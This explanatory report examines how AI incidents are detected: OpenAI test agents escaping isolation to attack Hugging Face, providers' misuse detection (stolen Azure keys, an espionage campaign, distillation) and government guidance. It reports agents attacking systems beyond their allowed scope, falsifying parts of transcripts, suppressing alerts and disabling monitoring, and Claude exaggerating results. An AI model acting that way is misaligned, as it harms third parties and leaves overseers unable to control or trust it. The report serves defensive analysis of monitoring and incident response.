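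Hugging Face has not published the time of its first useful alert, so its detection delay can only be estimated as a range. The first theft from its production systems was at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and the intruder's last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face must have noticed before then, so the delay was at most 2 days and 10 hours. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday, the delay was at least 43 hours.

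OpenAI's delay depends on what it had to notice.

| What OpenAI had to notice | Started | Noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on the internet again | 8 July, 00:06 | 19 July, 12:03 | 11 days 12 hours |
| Agents inside Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | 20 July | About 9 days |
| Agents in control of the package server, the first time | 26 June, 20:15 | 5 July, 19:50 | Just under 9 days |

The 9 days in the second row are the fairest comparison with Hugging Face, because both companies had the same break-in to find. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, says OpenAI didn't know for a week, which is correct if counted from the end of the attack. OpenAI learned of the attack only after it ended, so its monitoring did not limit the damage to Hugging Face.

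Detecting the intrusion was in one respect harder for OpenAI than for Hugging Face, because OpenAI had told tens of thousands of agents to attack software, while nobody should have been attacking anything on Hugging Face's workers. But OpenAI had much better evidence. It kept records of the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and some agents described the problem plainly. One wrote that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". OpenAI was not checking these records because its monitoring of such text had concentrated on agents that write code for its staff, not on research tests.

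Those records may not be perfectly reliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Even if METR is right, a reader would still have seen the attack, because so little of the record was false.

OpenAI's responders began shutting down the test at 17:37 on 19 July, more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents that were now attacking OpenAI's own research systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also took full control of one of the machines running the package server.

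### The alerts of 27 June and 5 July

OpenAI received two alerts before the agents ever reached Hugging Face's production systems, and people investigated both.

A security tool raised the 27 June alert after detecting a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which get a response. Agents had first taken control of the package server at most a little over a day earlier. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

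OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. The most likely reason is that the alert seemed harmless, since a port sweep is normal behaviour for a model told to hack something, as the model in ExploitGym was. The sweep did come from the test, but it was happening on a network that the test was never supposed to touch.

A week later the agents were so active that the package server stopped working. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and this time responders found a user account that no employee had created and other signs that somebody had administrator rights. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and rebuilt the server. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. This was a quick and competent response by the standards of an ordinary break-in.

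The responders treated the incident as a server fault rather than a problem with the models, and blocked one flaw. But OpenAI was about to run the models that had broken in again, on the same tasks and with another copy of the same server. Blocking one flaw would have been a reasonable repair against a human intruder, who might have moved on to an easier victim. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

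One team at OpenAI saw forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May, and the responders of 27 June saw the messages too. But OpenAI says their existence and importance "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July. Nobody put the three reports together and asked what the models were doing, and a better alarm would not have solved that. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. It has since begun writing rules on which model behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a test. METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the alerts, so the only account of these decisions is the company's own.

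### Whether the usual safeguards would have caught it

OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The statement covers several measures, and the evidence for them varies.

Content filters would surely have flagged the agents' replies as dangerous, but the flags would have done little to reveal the break-in at Hugging Face. Models have to write attacks in ExploitGym, so the filters would also have flagged honest attempts at the test. OpenAI had turned the filters off for that reason.

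OpenAI's products include standing instructions that tell the models to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding these instructions and the products' surrounding software cut the agents' tendency to attack outside systems to less than a hundredth of its former level. But even a few remaining attackers could do harm. As a rough illustration, a hundredth of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face is seven, and a single agent found the 14 credentials and shared them with the rest.

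**Automatic review** is the most relevant of the measures on OpenAI's products. A second model checks any action that needs special permission and can block it or refer it to a person. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. These experiments are also preliminary, and OpenAI already knew which records contained an attack. It would be useful to know how often the reviewer flags an agent that is behaving properly.

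OpenAI similarly says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has introduced in its research environment since July would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved the monitors in its investigation with hindsight from this incident. If the new system benefited from that work, the incident is an easy test for it.

An early alert would also have helped only if somebody acted on it. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have 200 false alarms to check. They had also already decided once that an accurate alarm didn't justify stopping the test. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This will interrupt some harmless research, but it may do more good than the monitor, because staff can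 no longer continue just because they have a plausible explanation.

### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security tools' warnings, most of which are harmless. The company says this system detected the intrusion by connecting several warnings.

Hugging Face's later technical report is less flattering than its first account. According to noze's summary, several tools produced warnings during the attack, but nothing raised their priority or combined them while it was happening. Rob Lee, writing for SANS, which trains security staff, adds that the early probes were individually too weak to trigger an escalation. Hugging Face's two accounts are compatible if the system connected the warnings late. The company also says it has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests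 that a weekend delay was part of the problem.

Lee recommends planting fake credentials, since agents can't easily tell them from real ones. Fake credentials work well against an intruder that tries almost everything it finds, and when one is used, defenders don't have to weigh the alarm against many weaker warnings. OpenAI is adding similar traps to its research systems.

After cutting the intruder off, Hugging Face had to work out what the intruder had done. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach adds up the daily totals in the company's report to 17,613 recorded actions, 7,677 of them on 11 July. Most had failed. The agents had also scrambled much of what they took, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from the Modal customer's application. The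 company says it used language models to decode and sort the records, and did in hours what would usually take days.

Hugging Face first sent attack commands and captured code to commercial models, but the providers' safety systems blocked the requests. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work". Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

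Hugging Face complained that the attacker had no usage policy to obey, while its own investigators were blocked by AI providers. The complaint is fair, but providers cannot easily tell victims from thieves. A log of working attack commands contains the same text whoever sends it, and a provider that accepted the sender's word would help both. The Stack quotes Anthropic's admission on 30 June that it deliberately set its filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures.

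Providers can avoid this problem by verifying customers in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for security work, but only after the attack. An investigator who applies during a break-in may not be approved in time, and an account with fewer restrictions would attract the people who steal and resell model access. Hugging Face and Lee both advise companies to test an open-weight model before they need one. That is realistic for a company with its own graphics processors, but Pell Boats would have to find a security firm that had already done it.

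Some uncertainty remained even with the models' help. Lee writes that investigators had trouble telling pieces of the test's code from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, and that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its systems from clean copies instead of trying to decide. Rebuilding a machine is expensive, but it works even if the analysis is wrong. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read its records and describes those agents as "often-unreliable".

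### Other tests that reached real systems

Like OpenAI, other developers have had models enter outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a wrong setting had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered other companies' systems during tests. The Decoder reports that METR has recorded dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, though not all involved anyone outside those companies.

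OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier, while Anthropic's only had to use a connection that someone had left open. Both developers had relied on the test being isolated. An owner can check that isolation without understanding the model, by trying to reach outside addresses from the test machine before each run and raising an alarm if any connection succeeds. OpenAI now plans regular automatic checks of this kind.

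Australia's government took much longer than Hugging Face to learn that it had been breached. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it at least two months later, in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials within days because it had found the intrusion itself. An owner that relies on others to report a breach can't respond until they have noticed it, understood what happened and decided to tell the owner.

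### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the complaint accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta calls this a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that harms the public. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes an allegation that OpenAI tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public".

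OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

Bonta also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The alerts of 27 June and 5 July give this allegation some support, because by then OpenAI's staff knew that agents had escaped their limits and taken over a server. OpenAI can answer that the people in charge did not know what the earlier teams had seen, and that an attack on the company's own server did not show that agents would attack someone else's.

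The complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure came after the July incident, so it isn't evidence of what OpenAI should have foreseen then. But it weakens the company's assurance that better monitoring would catch a similar attack, because the monitoring would have to keep running while agents tried to get around it.

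## How model providers look for misuse on their own services

OpenAI's agents broke out of a test that its own staff had set up. On a public service, a provider has to find misuse among millions of customers it doesn't know, most of whom are doing nothing wrong. In this section, the owner is that provider, meaning the developer or host that runs the model and receives the requests. Its advantage over a deployer such as Pell Boats is that it can compare each customer's traffic with everyone else's.

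### What each check can establish

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen API keys, describes the checks on the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models. Before making its first request, a customer must supply an accurate name, location and contact details and meet Microsoft's criteria.

Identity and payment checks establish who opened an account, or at least who claims to have. They don't expose a stolen key, because the company it was stolen from has already passed them. Fraudsters also open accounts with false names and stolen cards, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic can therefore demand proof of identity later if it sees signs that an account is reselling Claude or operating from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail to provide that proof.

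A provider can study the times, volumes and network addresses of a customer's requests without reading any text. These request patterns can show that software is sending the requests or that an account's use has suddenly changed, but they are poor evidence of purpose. For example, traffic can rise suddenly because a school has started marking essays with AI or because a thief is reselling the school's API key.

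Classifiers examine the text itself. On Azure, a set of models sorts each prompt and reply into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four levels of severity. By default, the service holds back each piece of a reply until the classifiers have passed it. A separate system records how often a customer's text triggers the classifiers and how severe that text is.

A classifier that checks whether text resembles forbidden content can miss harmful text that doesn't. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese company using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that the company advertised as fully human. At least 25,000 real people talked to them over two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like those for any role-play or companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the company made money from it.

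A user's intent is even harder to classify. Anthropic also describes two state-supported research projects in which scientists used Claude to redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. Its biology classifier allowed most of the work by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably identify intent in fields where the same knowledge can heal or harm. It eventually banned the accounts because their users were in a region it doesn't serve.

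Providers also group accounts that share payment methods, network addresses or timing. The accounts in a group may have only a reseller in common, because resellers mix many buyers' requests together. When Anthropic investigated accounts that Alibaba was using, it found that some also carried requests from two of Alibaba's competitors, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

As a last check, authorised Microsoft employees may read flagged prompts and replies and confirm or correct the software's classification. They can take context into account, but they see only what the software has flagged. Once Microsoft has confirmed enough abuse, it emails the customer and usually allows time to explain or fix the problem. If someone used a stolen key, the customer is the victim and might learn of the theft from this email before the bill arrives.

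### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, which would be very good performance. It would flag 99 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 840 hours, or roughly a month's work for five people.

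Reducing false alarms would help much more than raising the catch rate, since catching every harmful conversation would mean finding only one more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless conversations, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and one alarm in 11 would be real.

The provider can get a much bigger improvement from the same detector by counting flags per account. Suppose the conversations came from 100,000 accounts with 100 each, and five accounts produced all the harmful ones, 20 apiece. Reviewers now look only at accounts with at least three flags. To get the chance that an innocent account has three or more, subtract the chances of none, one and two from 1:

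1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹ − 4,950 × 0.001² × 0.999⁹⁸ ≈ 0.00015

About 15 of the 99,995 innocent accounts would reach three flags by accident, and all five guilty ones almost certainly would. Reviewers would have about 20 accounts to check, a quarter of them guilty, instead of 10,000 conversations. With a threshold of five flags, they could expect no innocent accounts.

This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are random, which is unrealistic. Security testing companies and toxicology laboratories routinely send text that looks like misuse. If 1,000 such accounts produced all the false alarms, ten each, all of them would meet the threshold. The five accounts that are misusing the service would then be among 1,005 flagged accounts, a worse proportion than before.

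Counting flags by account also fails if 100 accounts each produce a single harmful conversation, because probably none would reach three flags. Linking the accounts, for example through a shared payment card, can expose this misuse. Together they would have about 109 flags in 10,000 conversations, while chance alone would produce about ten.

### Storm-2139 and the stolen Azure keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images. Its investigators then found that the keys had been stolen. The details below about Storm-2139, the group behind the scheme, are Microsoft's allegations.

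The group's customers typed a description into a program called de3u, which sent it through a proxy to Azure with a stolen key. The proxy was a version of OAI Reverse Proxy, a program whose name Sysdig's researchers had also found in the first documented case of LLMjacking. De3u also reported when Azure had rejected a description, which helped the group learn how to get around the filters. The customers made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

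Identity checks did not help in this case because the stolen keys belonged to real customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The theft was discovered through the images, but a search for forbidden images would have missed part of the group. Microsoft later identified three more users who had gained access through the same scheme but did not appear to have made anything that broke its rules.

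The misuse continued after Microsoft found it. The earliest dated act in the complaint is on 26 July, and the fraud continued until at least 17 September, 53 days later. Microsoft says the thieves would have kept using the keys if it had not cancelled and replaced them. It doesn't explain why this took until September. The thieves had keys from several customers, so they may have switched to another whenever one stopped working.

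According to Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), Microsoft also filed a lawsuit in secret in December 2024, which the court made public the following month. In February 2025, Microsoft named four people, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It asked for damages, the defendants' profits, an order to stop them and control of a web domain they had used. A lawsuit can hold people liable when cancelling a key would only inconvenience them, but it is slow. Microsoft alleges that the group was still running the scheme in January 2025.

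### The espionage campaign of 2025

Unlike the Storm-2139 users, who asked for images that were plainly against the rules, the spies Anthropic caught a year later presented their requests as ordinary security work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company considers Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

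Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an attack and exploring the victim's network, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. The operators claimed to work for real security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. They also divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

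Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity was so sustained. At its busiest, the group sent thousands of requests, several a second. It also sent Claude far more data than it got back as text. Anthropic took this as evidence that Claude was sorting stolen files, since a person asking for advice would have wanted longer answers. Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators traced the rest of the operation, banned accounts as they found them and notified victims where they thought it appropriate. They used Claude to analyse the records.

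Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic named no victims and published no network addresses or file fingerprints that other defenders could look for in their own records. Readers therefore have to trust the company about the group's nationality and how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic also had something to gain, since it used the report to urge security teams to adopt AI. However, it also made the attack look less impressive by disclosing that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or secrets that were already public, so the operators had to check everything.

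Anthropic's September 2026 report is easier to check because it lists domains and addresses for some of its cases. Anthropic writes in the report that the spies' methods have since spread to every type of attacker it investigates, including people acting alone.

### The copying of Claude's answers

Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's next large disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), accuses three Chinese companies of doing it with Claude without permission, collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

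That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which would be modest for a business. The requests looked innocent too. In Anthropic's example, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, a request Pell's accountant might make. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also had shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, other companies' observations of the same users.

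Anthropic gives no dates for when it detected the three campaigns. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't say how long it watched MiniMax before cutting it off, or whether it could have acted sooner.

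Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, places the accusation in a long dispute over "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins". Anthropic has a stronger case on fraud than on harm, since false accounts and use from a banned region break its terms whatever the users do with the answers. On harm, Anthropic argues that copied models lose the original's safeguards, but it also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from catching up, and it used the disclosure to defend export controls that it already supported. It did not publish the account records behind its conclusions.

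Other evidence supports the accusation. Three American developers disclosed large-scale copying that February, according to Just Security, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. All three compete with the companies they accuse, but they probably did not all mistake ordinary traffic for copying.

The bans did not stop the misuse. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, about nine times the total it had reported in February for all three companies. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. After Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind such accounts before it acts, so that it can ban them together.

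| | Stolen Azure keys | Espionage campaign | Copying of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider that noticed | Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What gave it away | Prohibited images | Sustained activity | Similar requests from many linked accounts |
| When the provider noticed | Late July 2024 | Mid-September 2025 | Not published |
| When the misuse began | Before July 2024 | Not published | Not published |
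| After detection | Fraud continued until at least 17 September | Bans over ten days | Larger campaigns within months |

Nobody outside the companies can tell how long detection took in any of these cases, because neither provider has published an exact starting date. The September report does show that criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one of a company's AI keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They had obtained the company's keys from its software suppliers. Anthropic disrupted the group but doesn't make clear who noticed the stolen key, or whether its owner ever did.

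### What OpenAI and Google reported in 2026

Some of OpenAI's investigations began with evidence from outside its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp prompted the company to investigate a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud. Another investigation began with AI-written social media posts, which led OpenAI to a much larger operation built around a supposed think tank in Israel, according to its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

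Prompts can show a provider in detail what users are doing without revealing who employs them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports explaining how they kept fake social media accounts from being detected. OpenAI could read these plans and match generated text to posts on X, but it could not establish which institution a second group of users worked for.

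A provider may also see only part of an operation. The newest report, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October), covers Russian and Iranian propaganda. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes how the Russians set up a fake research centre and recruited people in Latin America, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been the recruits' own research, so it could continue even if OpenAI closed the ChatGPT accounts.

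Google can see more of an attack than most model developers, because it also runs a cloud and has Mandiant's incident investigators. Google says the May edition of its regular report on AI threats drew on Mandiant's cases and on activity in Gemini. The latest edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 16 November, covers the misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. It reports that attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents.

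SecurityBrief reports that in one case from the September edition, an intruder used a token exposed on GitHub to enter a company's cloud account, switched on AI services and then requested a higher quota of graphics hardware. The host receives such a request directly and can question it before the intruder runs up charges, whereas a developer that only supplies the model would see nothing until the prompts arrived. Google disabled accounts in several of its cases and used what it learned to improve its models' safeguards.

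### Misuse that providers can't see

People can spread harmless-looking requests across several accounts or services, so no provider sees enough of them to recognise the purpose. Companies can partly make up for this by exchanging leads, as WhatsApp and OpenAI did.

No provider monitors people who run an open-weight model on their own machine. Nobody monitors a stranger who uses one of the thousands of open Ollama servers either, unless the server's owner reads the logs. OpenAI notes that a Chinese strategy for covert online operations that it described in February emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on local machines. It finds it ironic that the people it caught in June were using an American service to criticise American AI. Those people may have been less careful than colleagues who followed the strategy, who would not appear in any OpenAI report.

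Strong safeguards on one model may also send people to another. Anthropic reports that employees of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, tried to copy the security skills of Claude Fable but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they considered less well protected. Both models still had a provider that could detect the misuse. If people switch to an open-weight model instead, the only evidence may be on the victims' machines.

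### How long to keep customers' prompts

Reviewers can investigate old conversations only if the provider has kept them. Microsoft stores Azure OpenAI prompts and replies for up to 30 days, separately for each customer and in the customer's geographic area. Its reviewers may open only flagged material, and they must use secured computers and get a manager's approval each time.

Some of the cases lasted longer than the thirty-day retention period. A prompt that a Storm-2139 user sent on 26 July would have been deleted by 25 August, more than three weeks before the last recorded misuse, unless investigators had saved a copy. Criminals used the stolen AI key for three weeks, which would just fit within the thirty days.

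Customers that can't let Microsoft examine their data, such as hospitals or law firms, may apply to have abuse monitoring switched off. Microsoft then stores none of their prompts. Content filters can still block a reply as the model writes it, but Microsoft can't later find out what someone did with a customer's stolen key. Anthropic lists the abuse of such arrangements among the ways researchers tied to foreign governments get around its controls.

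Customers have good reasons to want the exemption. Anthropic's own investigation shows how much a provider can learn about people who never chose to deal with it. Moonshot had been passing its customers' requests to Claude without telling them, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. One engineer's messages contained internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. Another user had uploaded surveillance data about one person whom cameras had tracked around Chengdu. Anthropic had to examine this traffic to discover Moonshot's practice, which meant it also saw this confidential information.

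Providers may also use what they see for purposes other than detecting misuse. In a discussion of biological research, Anthropic writes that "researchers inadvertently disclose secrets that contain valuable defensive information", and hopes that sharing early insights will help governments. A customer could reasonably accept a provider searching for stolen keys but object to it treating the customer's research as intelligence. Clear limits on how providers may use the data would therefore protect privacy more than storing it for a slightly shorter time.

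For Pell Boats, 30 days of storage is worth the privacy risk. Its prompts contain names and holiday dates, which matter to its customers, but a stolen key could bankrupt the company, and nobody at Pell reads the logs. A hospital has much more to lose from a leak. As with confidential computing, it can justify an exemption if it keeps its own prompt log and pays someone to read it.

A provider could also delete the text but keep the times, network addresses and payment details for longer. Anthropic relied heavily on such records to link the accounts that copied Claude. These records would help a provider find a reseller or a stolen key, but would not prove what anyone had asked. They are still personal data, because they show when and where somebody works.

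### Why bans don't reveal what providers miss

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigators. The share of offending accounts it caught is unknown, because a provider can't count the accounts it failed to notice. For example, 832 bans would be 92% of offenders if 900 accounts broke the rules, but 9% if 9,000 did.

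The increase from 16 million copied exchanges in February to 151 million in the summer is just as hard to interpret. Companies may have copied far more, Anthropic may have become better at detecting it, or both. The reports also leave out most of what the providers catch. Anthropic writes that it chose the most notable and novel cases, which are not typical misuse.

The cases that providers catch probably also differ from the ones they miss. Spies who send several requests a second, or thousands of accounts using the same prompt, are easier to notice than someone who asks a few careful questions a week. Attackers as a whole are therefore probably harder to detect than these reports suggest.

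Two companies that watch the same criminals could estimate the missing share with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose WhatsApp sends OpenAI a list of 50 ChatGPT accounts that belong to scammers, and OpenAI's own systems had already flagged 20 of them. That suggests the systems catch about 40% of such accounts. If they have flagged 400 in total, there are probably about 1,000:

400 × 50 ÷ 20 = 1,000

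The method assumes that WhatsApp's list is a fair sample, but scammers who are careless on one service are probably careless on the other, so the accounts that WhatsApp notices would be easier than average for OpenAI to catch. If so, the true total is higher than 1,000 and the share caught is lower than 40%.

A provider can also test its detectors by having staff secretly imitate misuse and counting how often the detectors flag it. This gives an exact catch rate for the imitations, but staff can imitate only the kinds of misuse they already know about.

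## Government guidance on deploying AI systems securely

Model providers can pay staff to test their detectors. Pell Boats has no detectors, so it depends mainly on setting up its system securely. Governments have published advice on how to do that. In this section, "owner" means the deployer, except in the parts on stolen models and reporting laws, where it means the developer.

### What the agencies advised in 2024

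*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is an 11-page guide that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Most of its advice is ordinary computer security, which is sensible because the intruders who took over Ray clusters and used open Ollama servers did not need AI-specific techniques.

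The agencies want the person responsible for the organisation's cybersecurity to be responsible for the AI system too. The deployer should ask the model's developer for a threat model, which describes the attacks to expect, and run the model in a hardened container or virtual machine. A firewall should allow only approved connections. The agencies also recommend assuming that an intruder is already inside and preparing a way to cut off all incoming connections at once.

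Model files, like other software, may contain malicious code. Deployers should check each file's signature or checksum and inspect the file in a separate environment before running it near anything valuable. They should also keep all code, models and settings in version control, which records every change and lets staff restore the last good version.

The agencies ask deployers to protect every exposed interface with a login and an encrypted connection, in addition to a firewall. Anyscale, by contrast, long considered a firewall enough for Ray. The agencies also tell deployers to check all input for malicious content, such as prompt injections. This advice looks weaker now that the EchoLeak email has passed a check designed to catch prompt injections.

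The access rules are strictest for administrators, who should work from specially secured computers and log in with multifactor authentication. The agencies also suggest requiring two people to act together to access the model's weights.

The agencies advise deployers to log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and to keep the logs where nobody can alter them. They also recommend automatic alerts for unusual activity, including very frequent or repetitive inputs. The burst of requests in CrowdStrike's case would have set off such an alert, but a shop translating its whole catalogue overnight would too. The agencies don't discuss how to handle false alarms.

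The guide contains about 40 recommendations and doesn't rank them, so a small company would struggle to know where to start. It also never mentions spending limits, which is understandable because Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking only a month after the guide came out.

### Who is supposed to follow it

The agencies wrote the guidance for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially those facing serious threats. They say it does not apply to organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others. NSA (2024) said it was meant to support defence contractors and the owners of National Security Systems, which are US government systems for classified, intelligence or military work.

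The guide therefore doesn't cover Pell, the canal-boat company, if it calls a developer's service with an API key. If Pell rents a machine and runs an open-weight model there, much of the advice applies, though the guide wasn't written for companies like it.

The agencies offer the guide "as is", without any warranty. It is not binding and sets no penalties, but a government department could make parts of it compulsory for a supplier by writing them into a contract.

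### What later documents add

NSA and several partner agencies followed it in May 2025 with a guide to AI data security, which covers tampering with the data used to train and run AI systems. It recommends recording where data came from and signing it, so that later changes can be detected. This would help Pell notice if somebody altered its cancellation terms, but it would not help with a malicious email from a stranger, because a signature proves only that a text is unchanged.

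The British government had published a voluntary code of practice that January. ETSI, a European standards body, then wrote a standard that builds on it, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) calls it the first global standard to set minimum security requirements for an AI system's whole life. The standard applies to any organisation that deploys an AI system within its own infrastructure, so it fits Pell better than the 2024 guide does.

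ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires deployers to log what the system and its users do ("shall"), but only recommends that they analyse those logs ("should"). A company could therefore meet every logging requirement without anyone reading the logs, which would make misuse harder to detect. The document also requires deployers to give an AI system only the access to other systems that it needs to work, which would stop Pell from letting its assistant read the whole booking database.

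In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two unfinished projects. One adapts its general cybersecurity framework to AI, covering the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and AI as a tool for defenders. NIST (2025) released a preliminary draft in December 2025. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, summarise a discussion the following month that was meant to inform the next draft. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May 2026, but NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still gives the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write instead of "artificial intelligence".)

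The other project starts from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security measures. An overlay selects and adapts the measures that suit one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays, including one for language-model assistants and two for agents. So far NIST has published a concept paper and an annotated outline. The outline covers only predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies, and not the chat assistants and agents that most of the attackers described here targeted.

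The newest guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, is about agents. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026 and wrote it with NSA and agencies from the same four allied countries. The 30-page document is the first from these five countries specifically on the security of agents, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. The agencies' central advice, as quoted by TinyFish, is to expect unexpected behaviour and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" before efficiency.

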